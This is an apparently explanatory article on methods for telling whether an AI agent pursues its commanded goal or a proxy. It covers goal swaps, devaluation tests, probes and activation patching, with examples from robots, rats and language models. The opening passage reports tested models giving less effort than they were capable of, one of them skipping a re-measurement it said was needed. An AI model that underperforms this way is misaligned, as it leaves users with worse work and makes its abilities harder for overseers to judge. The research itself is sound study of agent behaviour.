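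All the models tested in spring 2025 took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not enough to match its abilities. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the method doesn't depend on these particular models.

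Using a model's results on small tasks to judge its effort on a large one assumes that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. Otherwise, poor planning will look like a lack of effort. It also assumes that the model tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. Even a real lack of effort may be due to another goal, such as keeping answers short, which developers often train models to do. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

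More importantly for confounding, the formula uses returns, and a policy that follows a proxy can earn a high return. Correcting for ability makes failure more informative, but not success. For example, the two workers each obey in 86% of trials. A worker that turned at random would obey in 50%, and both workers can turn either way on every trial, so both score (0.86 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.72. That happens to equal the goal effect of the worker that follows its goal at any door, but the worker that follows door colour has a goal effect of zero.

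### What behaviour can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, but even unlimited observations in a single environment are not enough to determine the agent's goal. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits anything the agent does, and many less trivial rewards usually fit too. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes to resolve this ambiguity by observing behaviour across several tasks.

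In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the experimenter choose the environments in which the agent acts. The agent's behaviour in each environment rules out the rewards under which that behaviour would not have been optimal. An experimenter who can choose any environment can search for the reward by repeatedly picking one that narrows the range. With only a limited set of environments, the experimenter can at best try them all, and cannot tell apart any rewards that still fit.

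Arghal and colleagues point out that the positive result depends on strong assumptions: the agent must see everything relevant, act optimally for its reward, and generalise perfectly to new environments. Agents that rely on proxies violate the last assumption. The T-Maze agent goes to the wrong exit after sliding on ice, and an observer who assumed it was acting optimally would have to conclude that it wanted the −1 reward there. Designed environments are still useful for studying such agents, because they show how the agents behave when a correlation breaks. But inferring a reward from that behaviour is a separate problem, and it may have no good answer.

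Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict its behaviour, either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an AI system will do after an intervention. They assume that the system always picks the action it expects to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

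In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here A and B, to maximise the share of patients who recover. Blood pressure is either good or bad, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of that 40% recover with A, but only half of them, or 20% of all patients, recover with B. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes blood pressure good. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

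Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them. It could expect between 40% and 100% of all patients to recover with A, and between 20% and 80% with B. The advantage of A over B, in its view, lies somewhere between

0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8

Bellot and colleagues construct two complete sets of beliefs that match all the observations. The AI expects recovery rates of 80% with A and 20% with B under the first set, and 40% with A and 80% with B under the second. Its goal is the same under both, but it makes opposite choices. The observations lack overlap because some cases are missing, as with a manager that never says "right" at a red door.

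Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when the observations are enough to rule out a choice, and observing the AI in more environments narrows the bounds. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

They also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for recovery. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to recovery, behaviour in the old environment provides no information about choices in the new one. Suppose instead that the proxy counts at least 90% of patients who recover as healthy. The advantage of A then lies between −0.64 and 0.82. Those bounds are wider than before and still allow either choice, but they exclude the most extreme preferences. An observer can't infer the 90% figure from the AI's behaviour alone, and so must first assume something about the learned goal.

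### Attributing goals to language models

People are especially tempted to attribute goals to language models because the models can write out their reasons. Some researchers have inferred from such reasoning that a model had formed goals contrary to its instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that interpreting this reasoning is subjective, and that a goal that appears in an artificial scenario may rarely arise in real use. They prefer to put models in realistic simulations with other agents and observe features such as persistence, without assuming any mental states.

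A realistic simulation makes it easier to predict what a model will do once people use it. But it may also reproduce the correlations of ordinary use, in which case a goal and its proxy will still predict the same actions. Arghal and colleagues instead use a very artificial task that they can alter one feature at a time. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square and showed it the whole grid as text.

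Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's performance. This is evidence against the agent relying on simple habits, such as preferring to move right, which would have helped in some versions and hurt in others.

Arghal and colleagues also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 trials. A model pursuing the goal would do this, but so would one that was simply attracted to keys. When there was no door, the key was useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of trials. So it usually collected the key because the key was needed to reach the goal. Some attraction remained, since 75% of its wrong moves in the trials without a door were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association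 sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

An agent's wrong moves don't always count against attributing a goal to it. An agent that represents the grid incorrectly may choose a move that would be right if its representation were accurate. Arghal and colleagues estimated the model's representation of the grid from its internal activations and found that, on average, 58% of its wrong moves were optimal for the grid it seemed to represent.

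## Behavioural tests for confounds

A goal and its confound predict the same actions only while they occur together. An engineer can separate them by changing the goal, repainting the door or blocking the corridor. Without such a change, even a perfect record of obedience shows little about what causes the policy's actions, because the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes.

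### A procedure for one rival explanation

For the corridor robot, a test has five steps:

1. Name the rival explanation. "It turns left because the door is red" is specific enough to test. "It may have learned a shortcut" isn't.
2. Find a state where the rival and the goal predict different actions, such as a red door with the goal "right".
3. Check that the robot can perform both actions there.
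4. Intervene on one thing. To test the goal, change it and leave the door, the robot's position and its memory as they were.
5. Compare matched runs, using the same trained policy from the same saved state with and without the change.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that a trained machine can be copied, so an identical copy can serve as the baseline. Someone studying people or animals can't do this exactly. Identical copies may still act differently on the same input because they pick actions partly at random, so the comparison has to use repeated runs or the action probabilities themselves.

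They also distinguish between what a machine can do when the situation calls for it (an ability) and what it does when its abilities are intact (a disposition). The third step checks an ability so that the fourth can test a disposition. An engineer can look for occasions when the robot has already turned right at a red door. If there are none, rewarding a spare copy for turning right there may show whether the robot can do it. A copy that starts turning right within a few episodes probably had the skill already.

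### Swapping the goal

Suppose a worker follows its goal on a random 30% of trials. On the rest it follows the door colour, turning left at red doors and right at blue ones. Under the manager that keeps to its habit 90% of the time, this worker obeys whenever it follows the goal and also whenever the colour happens to agree:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93

If a coin toss picks the goal, the colour matches it only half the time, and obedience falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

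A goal swap replaces the commanded goal with another in the same state and compares the resulting actions. At a red door, this worker always goes left when told "left", and goes left 70% of the time when told "right". The total variation distance summarises the difference between two sets of action probabilities p and q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

The distance is 0 if both goals give the same action probabilities and 1 if they never lead to the same action. Here it is ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3, and it is the same at blue doors. The table compares this worker with the three from the earlier red-door examples. The last column gives the distance when an engineer repaints the door without changing the goal.

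| Worker | Obeys, usual manager | Obeys, random goals | Goal swapped | Door repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the goal | 86% | 50% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Follows the goal on 30% of trials | 93% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Obeys 60% of the time when goal and colour conflict | 96% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Obeys 86% of the time at any door | 86% | 86% | 0.72 | 0 |

Under the usual manager, the 30% worker obeys more often than the worker in the bottom row, although it responds less than half as strongly to the goal.

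Quite different workers can have the same average distance of 0.3. One might always follow its goal in 30% of corridors, say the well-lit ones, and always follow door colour in the others. Its obedience figures would match those of a worker that follows its goal 30% of the time in every corridor, but its distance would be 1 in the well-lit corridors and 0 in the others.

If the swap changes the action probabilities, the goal has a direct effect in that state. This doesn't show that the agent is trying to reach the goal, because the distance measures only the size of the change. A worker that always does the opposite of what it is told also scores 1. If the probabilities stay the same even though the two goals call for different actions, the goal has no direct effect at that moment. It may have had its effect earlier, as with the T-Maze agents, so an engineer should also swap the goal at the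 start of the episode.

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of test to simulated robots. Their policy receives the direction and distance to the goal, measured in a space the critic has learned. They changed only the direction, keeping the trained policy, the distance and the starting conditions fixed. In a U-shaped maze, across 42 start-goal pairs and four initial headings, the robot succeeded 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% with it reversed. In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still often touched the puck.

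These results leave little doubt that the direction affects what the robot does. But success at the original goal would fall whether the robot pursued the new direction or was merely confused by an unfamiliar input. Counting how often the robot reaches the place indicated by the new input would distinguish these cases.

Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. They replaced the final goal with either a point halfway along the shortest route to it or a point equally far away but off the route. Only the off-route point should change the next action much. They compared the old and new actions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The cosine averaged 0.789 for points on the route and −0.072 for points off it. This difference would be unlikely if unusual inputs had merely disrupted the policy.

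When actions are continuous, another measurement takes fewer resources. Zhou and colleagues compute the goal and state Jacobians, the derivatives of the policy's average action with respect to the goal and the state, which describe only the effects of small changes. A robot at a fork may ignore a goal that moves by a centimetre and still change course when the goal moves to the other branch, so a goal Jacobian near zero doesn't replace a test that swaps the goal.

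### Putting a range on the estimate

If the engineer can read the action probabilities from the network, each swap gives an exact distance for its state, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of states. With n independently chosen states, a mean distance m and a standard deviation d, an approximate 95% range is

m ± 1.96 d / √n

Often only the actions are visible. Suppose a coin picks "left" or "right" at each of 1,000 doors and the 30% worker obeys at 650. With two goals and two actions, the share of trials in which a worker obeys is

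q = ½ [P(left | do("left")) + P(right | do("right"))] = ½ (1 + goal effect)

so the estimated goal effect is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. The standard error of q is √(q(1 − q)/n), or about 0.015, and doubling q doubles the error to 0.03. The 95% range for the goal effect is therefore about 0.24 to 0.36. With 100 doors it would be 0.11 to 0.49. The same calculation makes a negative result more informative. If a worker obeys at 500 of 1,000 doors, the range is −0.06 to 0.06, which excludes an average effect of any size but leaves room for a small one.

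The formulas assume independent trials, but many trials from a few trained agents are not independent. For example, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts agents' destinations partly from an estimate of their beliefs. Marking a destination as closed in that estimate lowered its predicted probability, with a p-value below one in a million when the analysis treated all 480 test episodes as independent. But the episodes came from only 15 agents, and grouping them by agent raised the p-value to 0.052, although the effect remained clear for a separate set of new agents. For a training method, the independent unit is usually the training run, so a thousand swaps on one policy provide little evidence about what another run would produce.

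Estimates of the total variation distance from sampled actions also tend to be too high, because taking absolute values makes chance differences positive. If a worker turns left half the time whatever its goal, 50 trials under each goal will give an average distance of about 0.08. An engineer can shuffle the goal labels among the trials many times and recompute the distance each time. If the distance with the original labels is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the data contain no good evidence that the goal affects the worker's actions.

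### Randomising or removing the goal

Goal randomisation suits physical robots because their exact state cannot be saved and restored. A coin toss chooses the goal at the start of each run. If the robot behaves differently under the two goals, the goal has a total effect on behaviour from that point on. A negative result rules out a large average effect, but the goal could still have opposite effects at doors of different colours that cancel out in the average. Randomisation also needs more trials than a swap because the runs it compares differ in other ways.

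Removing the goal input from a trained policy gives results that are harder to interpret, although the test seems simpler. If the robot behaves as before, the state was enough to produce the behaviour, but the robot may still respond to a goal when it has one. If the behaviour breaks down, the network depended on the goal input in some way, perhaps only because it had never received a blank one. A blank input can also be a valid goal. For example, if the goal is a displacement from the current position, a vector of zeros means "stay here".

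A safer baseline is the average of the action probabilities over goals drawn at random from those used in training. For the 30% worker at a red door, "left" gives a 100% chance of going left and "right" gives 70%, so the baseline is 85%. The instruction "left" raises the chance of going left by only 15 percentage points above that baseline.

### Changing the scene or blocking the route

Repainting the door while keeping the goal fixed directly tests the rival explanation that door colour affects the action. If the action changes, colour does affect it, but this is evidence of a confound only when colour is irrelevant to the goal. A robot with the goal "go through the red door" should respond to the paint. If the action doesn't change, colour has no direct effect in that state under that goal, but the carpet might.

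Researchers can test language-model agents the same way. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a human decision-making task to study how an agent's surroundings shape its choices. A nudge changes how options appear but not their value for the task, so an agent's response to it is hard to attribute to the goal.

A forced detour blocks the usual route and leaves another open. If the robot reaches the same place by different moves, it wasn't repeating a fixed sequence, and a rule like "move right" becomes an unlikely explanation. But a detour can't show which of two outcomes in the same place the robot is pursuing, such as a coin and the end of the corridor, so the coin must be moved as well. If the robot fails on a detour, it may have had only a habit, lost track of a goal it was storing in its position, or never learned to navigate the other route.

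### Making the outcome less valuable

Psychologists studying these questions could not overwrite a rat's goal, so they change the value of an outcome instead, a method called outcome devaluation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts the first such experiment, from 1981, in which Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Away from the lever, they then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A control group also received pellets and injections, but not together.

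Afterwards, the rats could press the lever but received no pellets. Rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the control group. Withholding the pellets is essential, because otherwise a rat could press out of habit, get a disgusting pellet and learn to stop. Since pressing itself had never been punished, the rats must have connected it with the pellets and what the pellets were now worth.

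Balleine and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily such a test can miss this connection. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse. After one session with a sucrose solution as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. During that session, the two groups had performed the first action at similar rates (5.8 and 5.5 times a minute) and the second action at similar rates (6.9 and 6.5 times a minute). In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

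The first action may not be a habit, although it looks like one. In a second experiment, all the rats received immediate injections, and half then tasted the sucrose again. That half performed the first action less. The earlier group had apparently kept performing it because they had not yet experienced the sucrose as unpleasant, or at least because the action had not come to depend on the sucrose's new value.

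Long practice can produce habits, but the amount of practice doesn't reliably predict whether a habit has formed. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats that could press a lever at any time formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Rats that earned rewards only during a 30-second tone were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, but they did form a habit when every tone brought a reward. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

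A devaluation test on an artificial agent must give the agent a way to detect that the outcome has lost its value. If an engineer edits the reward function but leaves the network's weights and inputs alone, the agent's action probabilities cannot change, so its behaviour will appear habitual regardless of what it has learned. The change has to reach the agent through an input it has learned to use, or through further training on the outcome alone. For example, a robot might learn to fetch batteries from one room and paper from another, and then receive a message that nobody needs batteries. If it then goes to the battery room less often and the paper room as often as before, its choice depends on the value of the batteries. If it goes to both rooms less often, the message might just have disrupted its behaviour.

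Passing the test doesn't show that an agent plans ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a successor representation passes too. This is a stored table M(s, s′) of how much time the agent can expect to spend in each future state s′ after s, with later visits counting for less. The agent values a state by

V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R is the reward in each state. If R falls for one outcome, V changes at once, without any simulation of the route. If a corridor closes, however, M is out of date and the agent has to relearn it. An agent of this kind still chooses in light of its outcomes, so devaluation can support attributing a goal even when it leaves open how the agent pursues it.

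### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as valuable as before but makes the action unnecessary. The strength of the contingency is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when a rat presses a lever, and never otherwise. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with probability 0.05 in the other seconds too. ΔP falls from 0.05 to 0, although a pellet still follows each press just as often. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* treats a fall in responding after such a change as one of the two defining signs of goal-directed behaviour. The other is sensitivity to devaluation.

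Free pellets may also reduce pressing because the rat is busy eating. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* controlled for this by delivering only one action's outcome for free and comparing that action with another whose outcome the rats still had to earn. A drop in only the first action shows that the rats are sensitive to the contingency. No drop could mean that the action is a habit or that the rats haven't had time to notice the change.

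*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) adapts the method to an artificial learner. For between 100 and 2,000 trials, "lever press" gave a reward of 1 half the time and "leisure" always gave 0.1. The lever then gave no reward for 750 trials, and the researchers measured how often the learner still chose it. In the contingency degradation condition, leisure continued to give 0.1. This is closer to stopping the pellets than to the animal version, because no free rewards replace the lost ones. The 750 trials are also plenty for a learner with no representation of outcomes to abandon the lever by trial and error, so the result measures how quickly the learner unlearns its old choice.

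In a yoked design, one subject earns rewards by its actions and its twin receives matching rewards whatever it does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies this design to copies of a language model and finds that they learn a later task differently depending on whether their actions controlled the earlier rewards. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the twins begin with identical weights, but it tests the effect of an agent's history, not whether the agent is pursuing the reward.

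With language models, researchers have more often reversed which option is rewarded. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had models choose between two options whose payoffs switched, and the models adapted rigidly, as the title indicates. A model that keeps choosing the old option may be obeying an explicit rule rather than acting from habit. *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies* tested this by including a rule in some prompts but not others. Models played rock-paper-scissors against a choice of two opponents, one of whom they could beat 70% of the time, and the opponents' odds reversed after 40 rounds. If a model sticks with the old opponent only when the prompt contains a rule, it is following the rule rather than a habit formed during the game.

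### Habits that imitate planning

The two-step task was meant to distinguish planning from habit without devaluing a reward. A person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30% of trials each leads to the other state. A second choice then brings a reward or nothing, with probabilities that drift over time.

Trials with a rare transition help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in b and wins. A simple habit learner tends to choose A again because it strengthens whatever it did before the reward, while a planner tends to switch to B because B is the usual way to reach b. Planning should therefore appear as an interaction between reward and transition type, in which a reward encourages repetition after a common transition and switching after a rare one.

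Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents whose strategies they knew. In the original task, the planner won 55.7% of trials and the simple habit learner won 55.8%. Because planning gave no advantage there, they studied a version with fewer rare transitions, only one option in each second state, and reward probabilities of 80% and 20% that swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the habit learner won 59.4%.

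In this version they found a strategy that imitates planning without looking ahead at all. A "reward-as-cue" agent learns a fixed response to each possible ending of the previous trial:

| Previous trial, after choosing A | Simple habit | Planner | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, reward | Favours A | Favours A | A |
| State a, no reward | Favours B | Favours B | B |
| State b, reward | Favours A | Favours B | B |
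| State b, no reward | Favours B | Favours A | A |

The last two columns agree in every row. The strategy works because a reward in b usually means b is the better state for now, and B usually leads to b. The location of the last reward is a proxy feature for the action that planning would select.

Looking further back distinguishes this agent from a planner, because its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's depend on several. But this check doesn't distinguish a planner from a "latent-state" agent, which keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and has one habitual response for each possibility. The latent-state agent earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar even over several trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which model assigned the choices a higher probability, but they had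 ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas people typically complete about 200 trials.

The usual analysis can also go wrong for an agent that doesn't use transitions in any way. In the modified task, the simple habit learner itself showed the interaction that was supposed to indicate planning. When its learned values strongly favour one action, that action is more often the right one, and the learner is also likely to repeat it. Right choices in turn make rewards after common transitions more frequent. The graph contains a backdoor path:

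transition and reward ← right choice ← learned values → next choice

Adding a variable for whether the choice was right blocks this path. With that variable included, the interaction disappeared for the habit learner. It shrank by about a third for the planner but remained clear.

To make imitation harder, Akam and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to b. After a reward in b, the agent should then choose A, so a fixed response of choosing B is wrong. A planner that tracks the transitions can adjust. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* tests an artificial agent on a version in which a cue announces each reversal. But if the cue shows which arrangement is in force, a learner could acquire a separate set of habits for each cue. Passing the test rules out only the habits that the experimenter has thought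 of, and an extensively trained agent has had many opportunities to find others.

### When a negative result misleads

When either of two causes is enough to produce an action, changing one at a time can make both seem irrelevant. Suppose a robot turns left if its goal is "left" or the door is red, and turns right otherwise. If it starts at a red door with the goal "left", changing only the goal or only the door's colour won't change the turn, because the other cause is still present. Changing both makes the robot turn right, so an engineer should test all four combinations of goal and colour, not just single changes from one starting point.

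Limited capability can also hide a goal's influence, as with the jammed wheel. The robot must have the skill in the state being tested. A robot that turns right at blue doors may be unable to do so at red ones, where it may never have practised.

The combination of goal and state needed to test for a confound is often missing from training. If "right" never came up at a red door, a robot that turns left there may be following the colour, or its network may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar pair. It can help to test another unfamiliar pair unrelated to the rival explanation, such as "left" at a green door. If the robot acts erratically there too, unfamiliarity is a plausible cause. Either way, nobody should rely on this robot to turn right at red doors.

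### When a positive result misleads

A goal can change an agent's actions even if the agent doesn't pursue it. For example, an agent told "right" might slow down, or it might head for the place where a named object used to be, as some robots did when researchers changed their instructions. Researchers can test for this by predicting the specific outcome before they change the goal, then checking for it from several starting points and with the target in more than one place. If the robot reaches the new target each time, a mere disruption of its behaviour can't explain the result.

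Changes to the scene often alter more than the experimenter intended. A newly painted door may also be shinier, and moving the cheese in a maze changes several distances at once. A sham change helps identify such side effects. The experimenter can repaint a red door the same red, or move an object that should be irrelevant as far as the cheese was moved. Adams and Dickinson's control rats served this purpose because they had also eaten the pellets and been ill, and differed only in that the two were not paired.

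## Tests on internal activations

Behavioural tests change an agent's inputs and record what it does. An engineer with access to the agent's neural network can also examine the steps in between. The network computes its output in a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its activations. If the agent acts on its goal, the goal must affect these numbers. But activations can also contain information about a goal that has no effect on what the agent does.

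### Reading a goal with a probe

To train a probe to read the goal from the activations of a worker that meets red and blue doors, an engineer would:

1. Run the worker on a few thousand trials and record the activations h of one layer in each.
2. Label each recording with the goal that the manager issued.
3. Train a classifier on most of the recordings. A linear probe learns a list of weights w_k for each goal k and picks the goal with the highest score w_k · h.
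4. Measure how often the probe names the right goal in the remaining recordings.

Suppose the layer encodes the colour of the door but not the goal. If the manager sets the goal "left" at red doors and "right" at blue doors 90% of the time, a probe can predict the goal from the colour alone and be right in 90% of trials. The probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of the best predictor that uses only the state, rather than with the 50% expected from random guessing.

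Breaking the correlation is better still. If a coin toss picks the goals, a probe that reads door colour drops to 50% accuracy, and a probe can beat that only if the layer contains the goal itself. The engineer should train the probe on such trials too, because if the manager's goals always follow door colour, the probe can fit the training data equally well by reading either one.

Even a perfect score on random goals doesn't show that the worker uses its goal. The goal is one of the worker's inputs, so the first layers almost certainly contain it, and later layers may pass it along even if it doesn't affect the action.

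### Controls for probes

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced for this. They train a second probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why a probe's accuracy should be compared with a control's. In each of six language models, a probe for an object's colour had the right answer among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. However, there were only about eight colours to choose from, and the control probe did as well or better in every model.

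A probe can have high selectivity for a property when the activations encode only a confounder of it. Door colour predicts the manager's goals but not random labels, so a probe that reads door colour would score 90% on the goals and about 50% on the labels. Its selectivity would be high even if the layer contained no goal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which goes too far when the property has a confounder.

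In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave the language model Gemma 4 31B a description of a small branching graph, had it choose between two first steps, and probed its activations for a state on the branch it had not chosen. The original target was useless because, in all 300 pilot graphs, it was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. With a better target, the probe was right about both graphs in only 2.0% of 293 related pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice.

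Sion then found that a probe could get the answer by elimination, because identifying the state on the chosen branch helps to determine the other state. To prevent this, it built pairs of graphs in which the correct answer switched from one candidate to the other while the model's choice and the probe's information about the candidates stayed the same. A decoder that relies only on what stayed the same must give the same answer for both graphs, so it is right at most half the time. The probe scored 52.1%, which is not significantly above 50%, although it had passed its positive controls. Sion concludes only that this probe did not find the information, which the model may still have.

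For such pairs, two independent guesses between two candidates are both right 25% of the time, but a decoder that has no information about the correct answers can get both right up to 50% of the time if it tends to give the two graphs different answers. Because this makes the chance level easy to get wrong, Sion scored each graph separately.

### Activation patching

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can decode, researchers have to change the activations. Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes. For the corridor robot, an engineer could save one layer's activations at a red door with the goal "right", then run the robot at the same door with the goal "left" and replace that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the robot now turns right, the goal influences its turn through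 that layer. If the robot ignores its goal, it will still turn left, even though a probe may decode "right" from the patched layer.

The choice of input for the saved activations can reintroduce confounding. If they came from an input with a blue door and the goal "right", a change in the agent's turn could be due to either the colour or the goal. The two inputs should differ only in the variable being tested, or the engineer should add a control patch from an input where that variable is the same and everything else differs.

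*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a related method that removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the network's main task. Zhang and colleagues instead intervened on the connections between parts of a network, by blocking attention routes in a robot policy.

### The channels that track the cheese

The mouse network in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* receives no goal as input, so the researchers searched its activations for the location of the cheese instead. A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. The researchers inspected the channels visually and found 11 with high activations at the cheese's position. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

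They then patched these 11 channels with activations from other mazes and checked the mouse's most probable move at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The walls differed in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse through the cheese's location. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information that affects the move.

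A figure of 40% may seem low, but the mouse often heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, so moving the real cheese would also leave many of its choices unchanged. The researchers also patched 11 other channels picked at random, and measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
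|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only in the tracking channels. The researchers considered this result weaker than they would expect if those channels carried only the cheese's location. The changes are no doubt small partly because the cheese is irrelevant to the next move in most squares.

The researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A mouse that took each correct step with those probabilities would complete a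 ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively.

The edit gave only partial control over where the mouse went. It worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, and its size had to be tuned by the researchers. Placing real cheese on a square drew the mouse there more strongly than any edit did, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese through circuits the researchers had not found.

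### A goal or a belief

The edited mouse might treat the edited location as a place to go, or it might represent cheese there and respond as it does to any cheese. The second case would be like a person who walks to the wrong cupboard for coffee because they are wrong about where it is, but who still wants coffee.

Most of the evidence favours the second description. When the researchers patched in a cheese location far from the corner, the mouse ignored it, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. The channels seem to supply a location, and something later in the network seems to determine whether the mouse goes there.

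The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. In most of the mazes they examined, the mouse then behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This suggests that subtracting the vector doesn't make the mouse want cheese less, since that effect should occur wherever the cheese is.

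The paper nevertheless calls the channels goal representations. This is reasonable if having a goal means having an internal state that represents it and produces the behaviour. But editing a map of the cheese doesn't show that the network has a separate preference for cheese. An edit that made the mouse avoid cheese everywhere, or pursue some other object instead, would be better evidence. The closest the study comes to such an edit is a vector computed by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse toward the corner, and the researchers suggest that it raises the corner's priority. But it might only signal that the path is open, and subtracting it had no effect.

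In some agents the distinction between goal and belief hardly applies. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that receives a single commanded goal g and no external reward. It learns a vector ψ(s) for each state, and they prove, under an assumption about training, that its objective amounts to seeking states where

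ψ(s) · ψ(g)

is high, which means states that resemble the goal in the agent's own representation. They describe this similarity both as an implicit reward and as the agent's belief about where the goal is.

To test this, they set the vectors of a patch in one room of a maze equal to ψ(g). The agent visited that room much more and often detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they set a whole room's vectors to −ψ(g), the agent avoided the room and found other routes. When they started the agent close to the goal, it went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, although a shorter path led to the goal itself. The commanded goal clearly affects this agent, but through a learned resemblance, which can act as a proxy feature inside the network.

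### A language model in grid worlds

Arghal and colleagues used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid one step at a time. They generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to dense mazes, ran the model ten times on each, and compared its moves with the shortest path. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. An agent trying to reach the goal with limited skill would show this pattern. The accuracy expected from random moves also varies with the layout. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so random moves would be right about half the time, while in a dense maze usually only one does.

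Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference across 300 pairs. That sample is large enough to rule out a strong preference for particular directions, but not a slight one.

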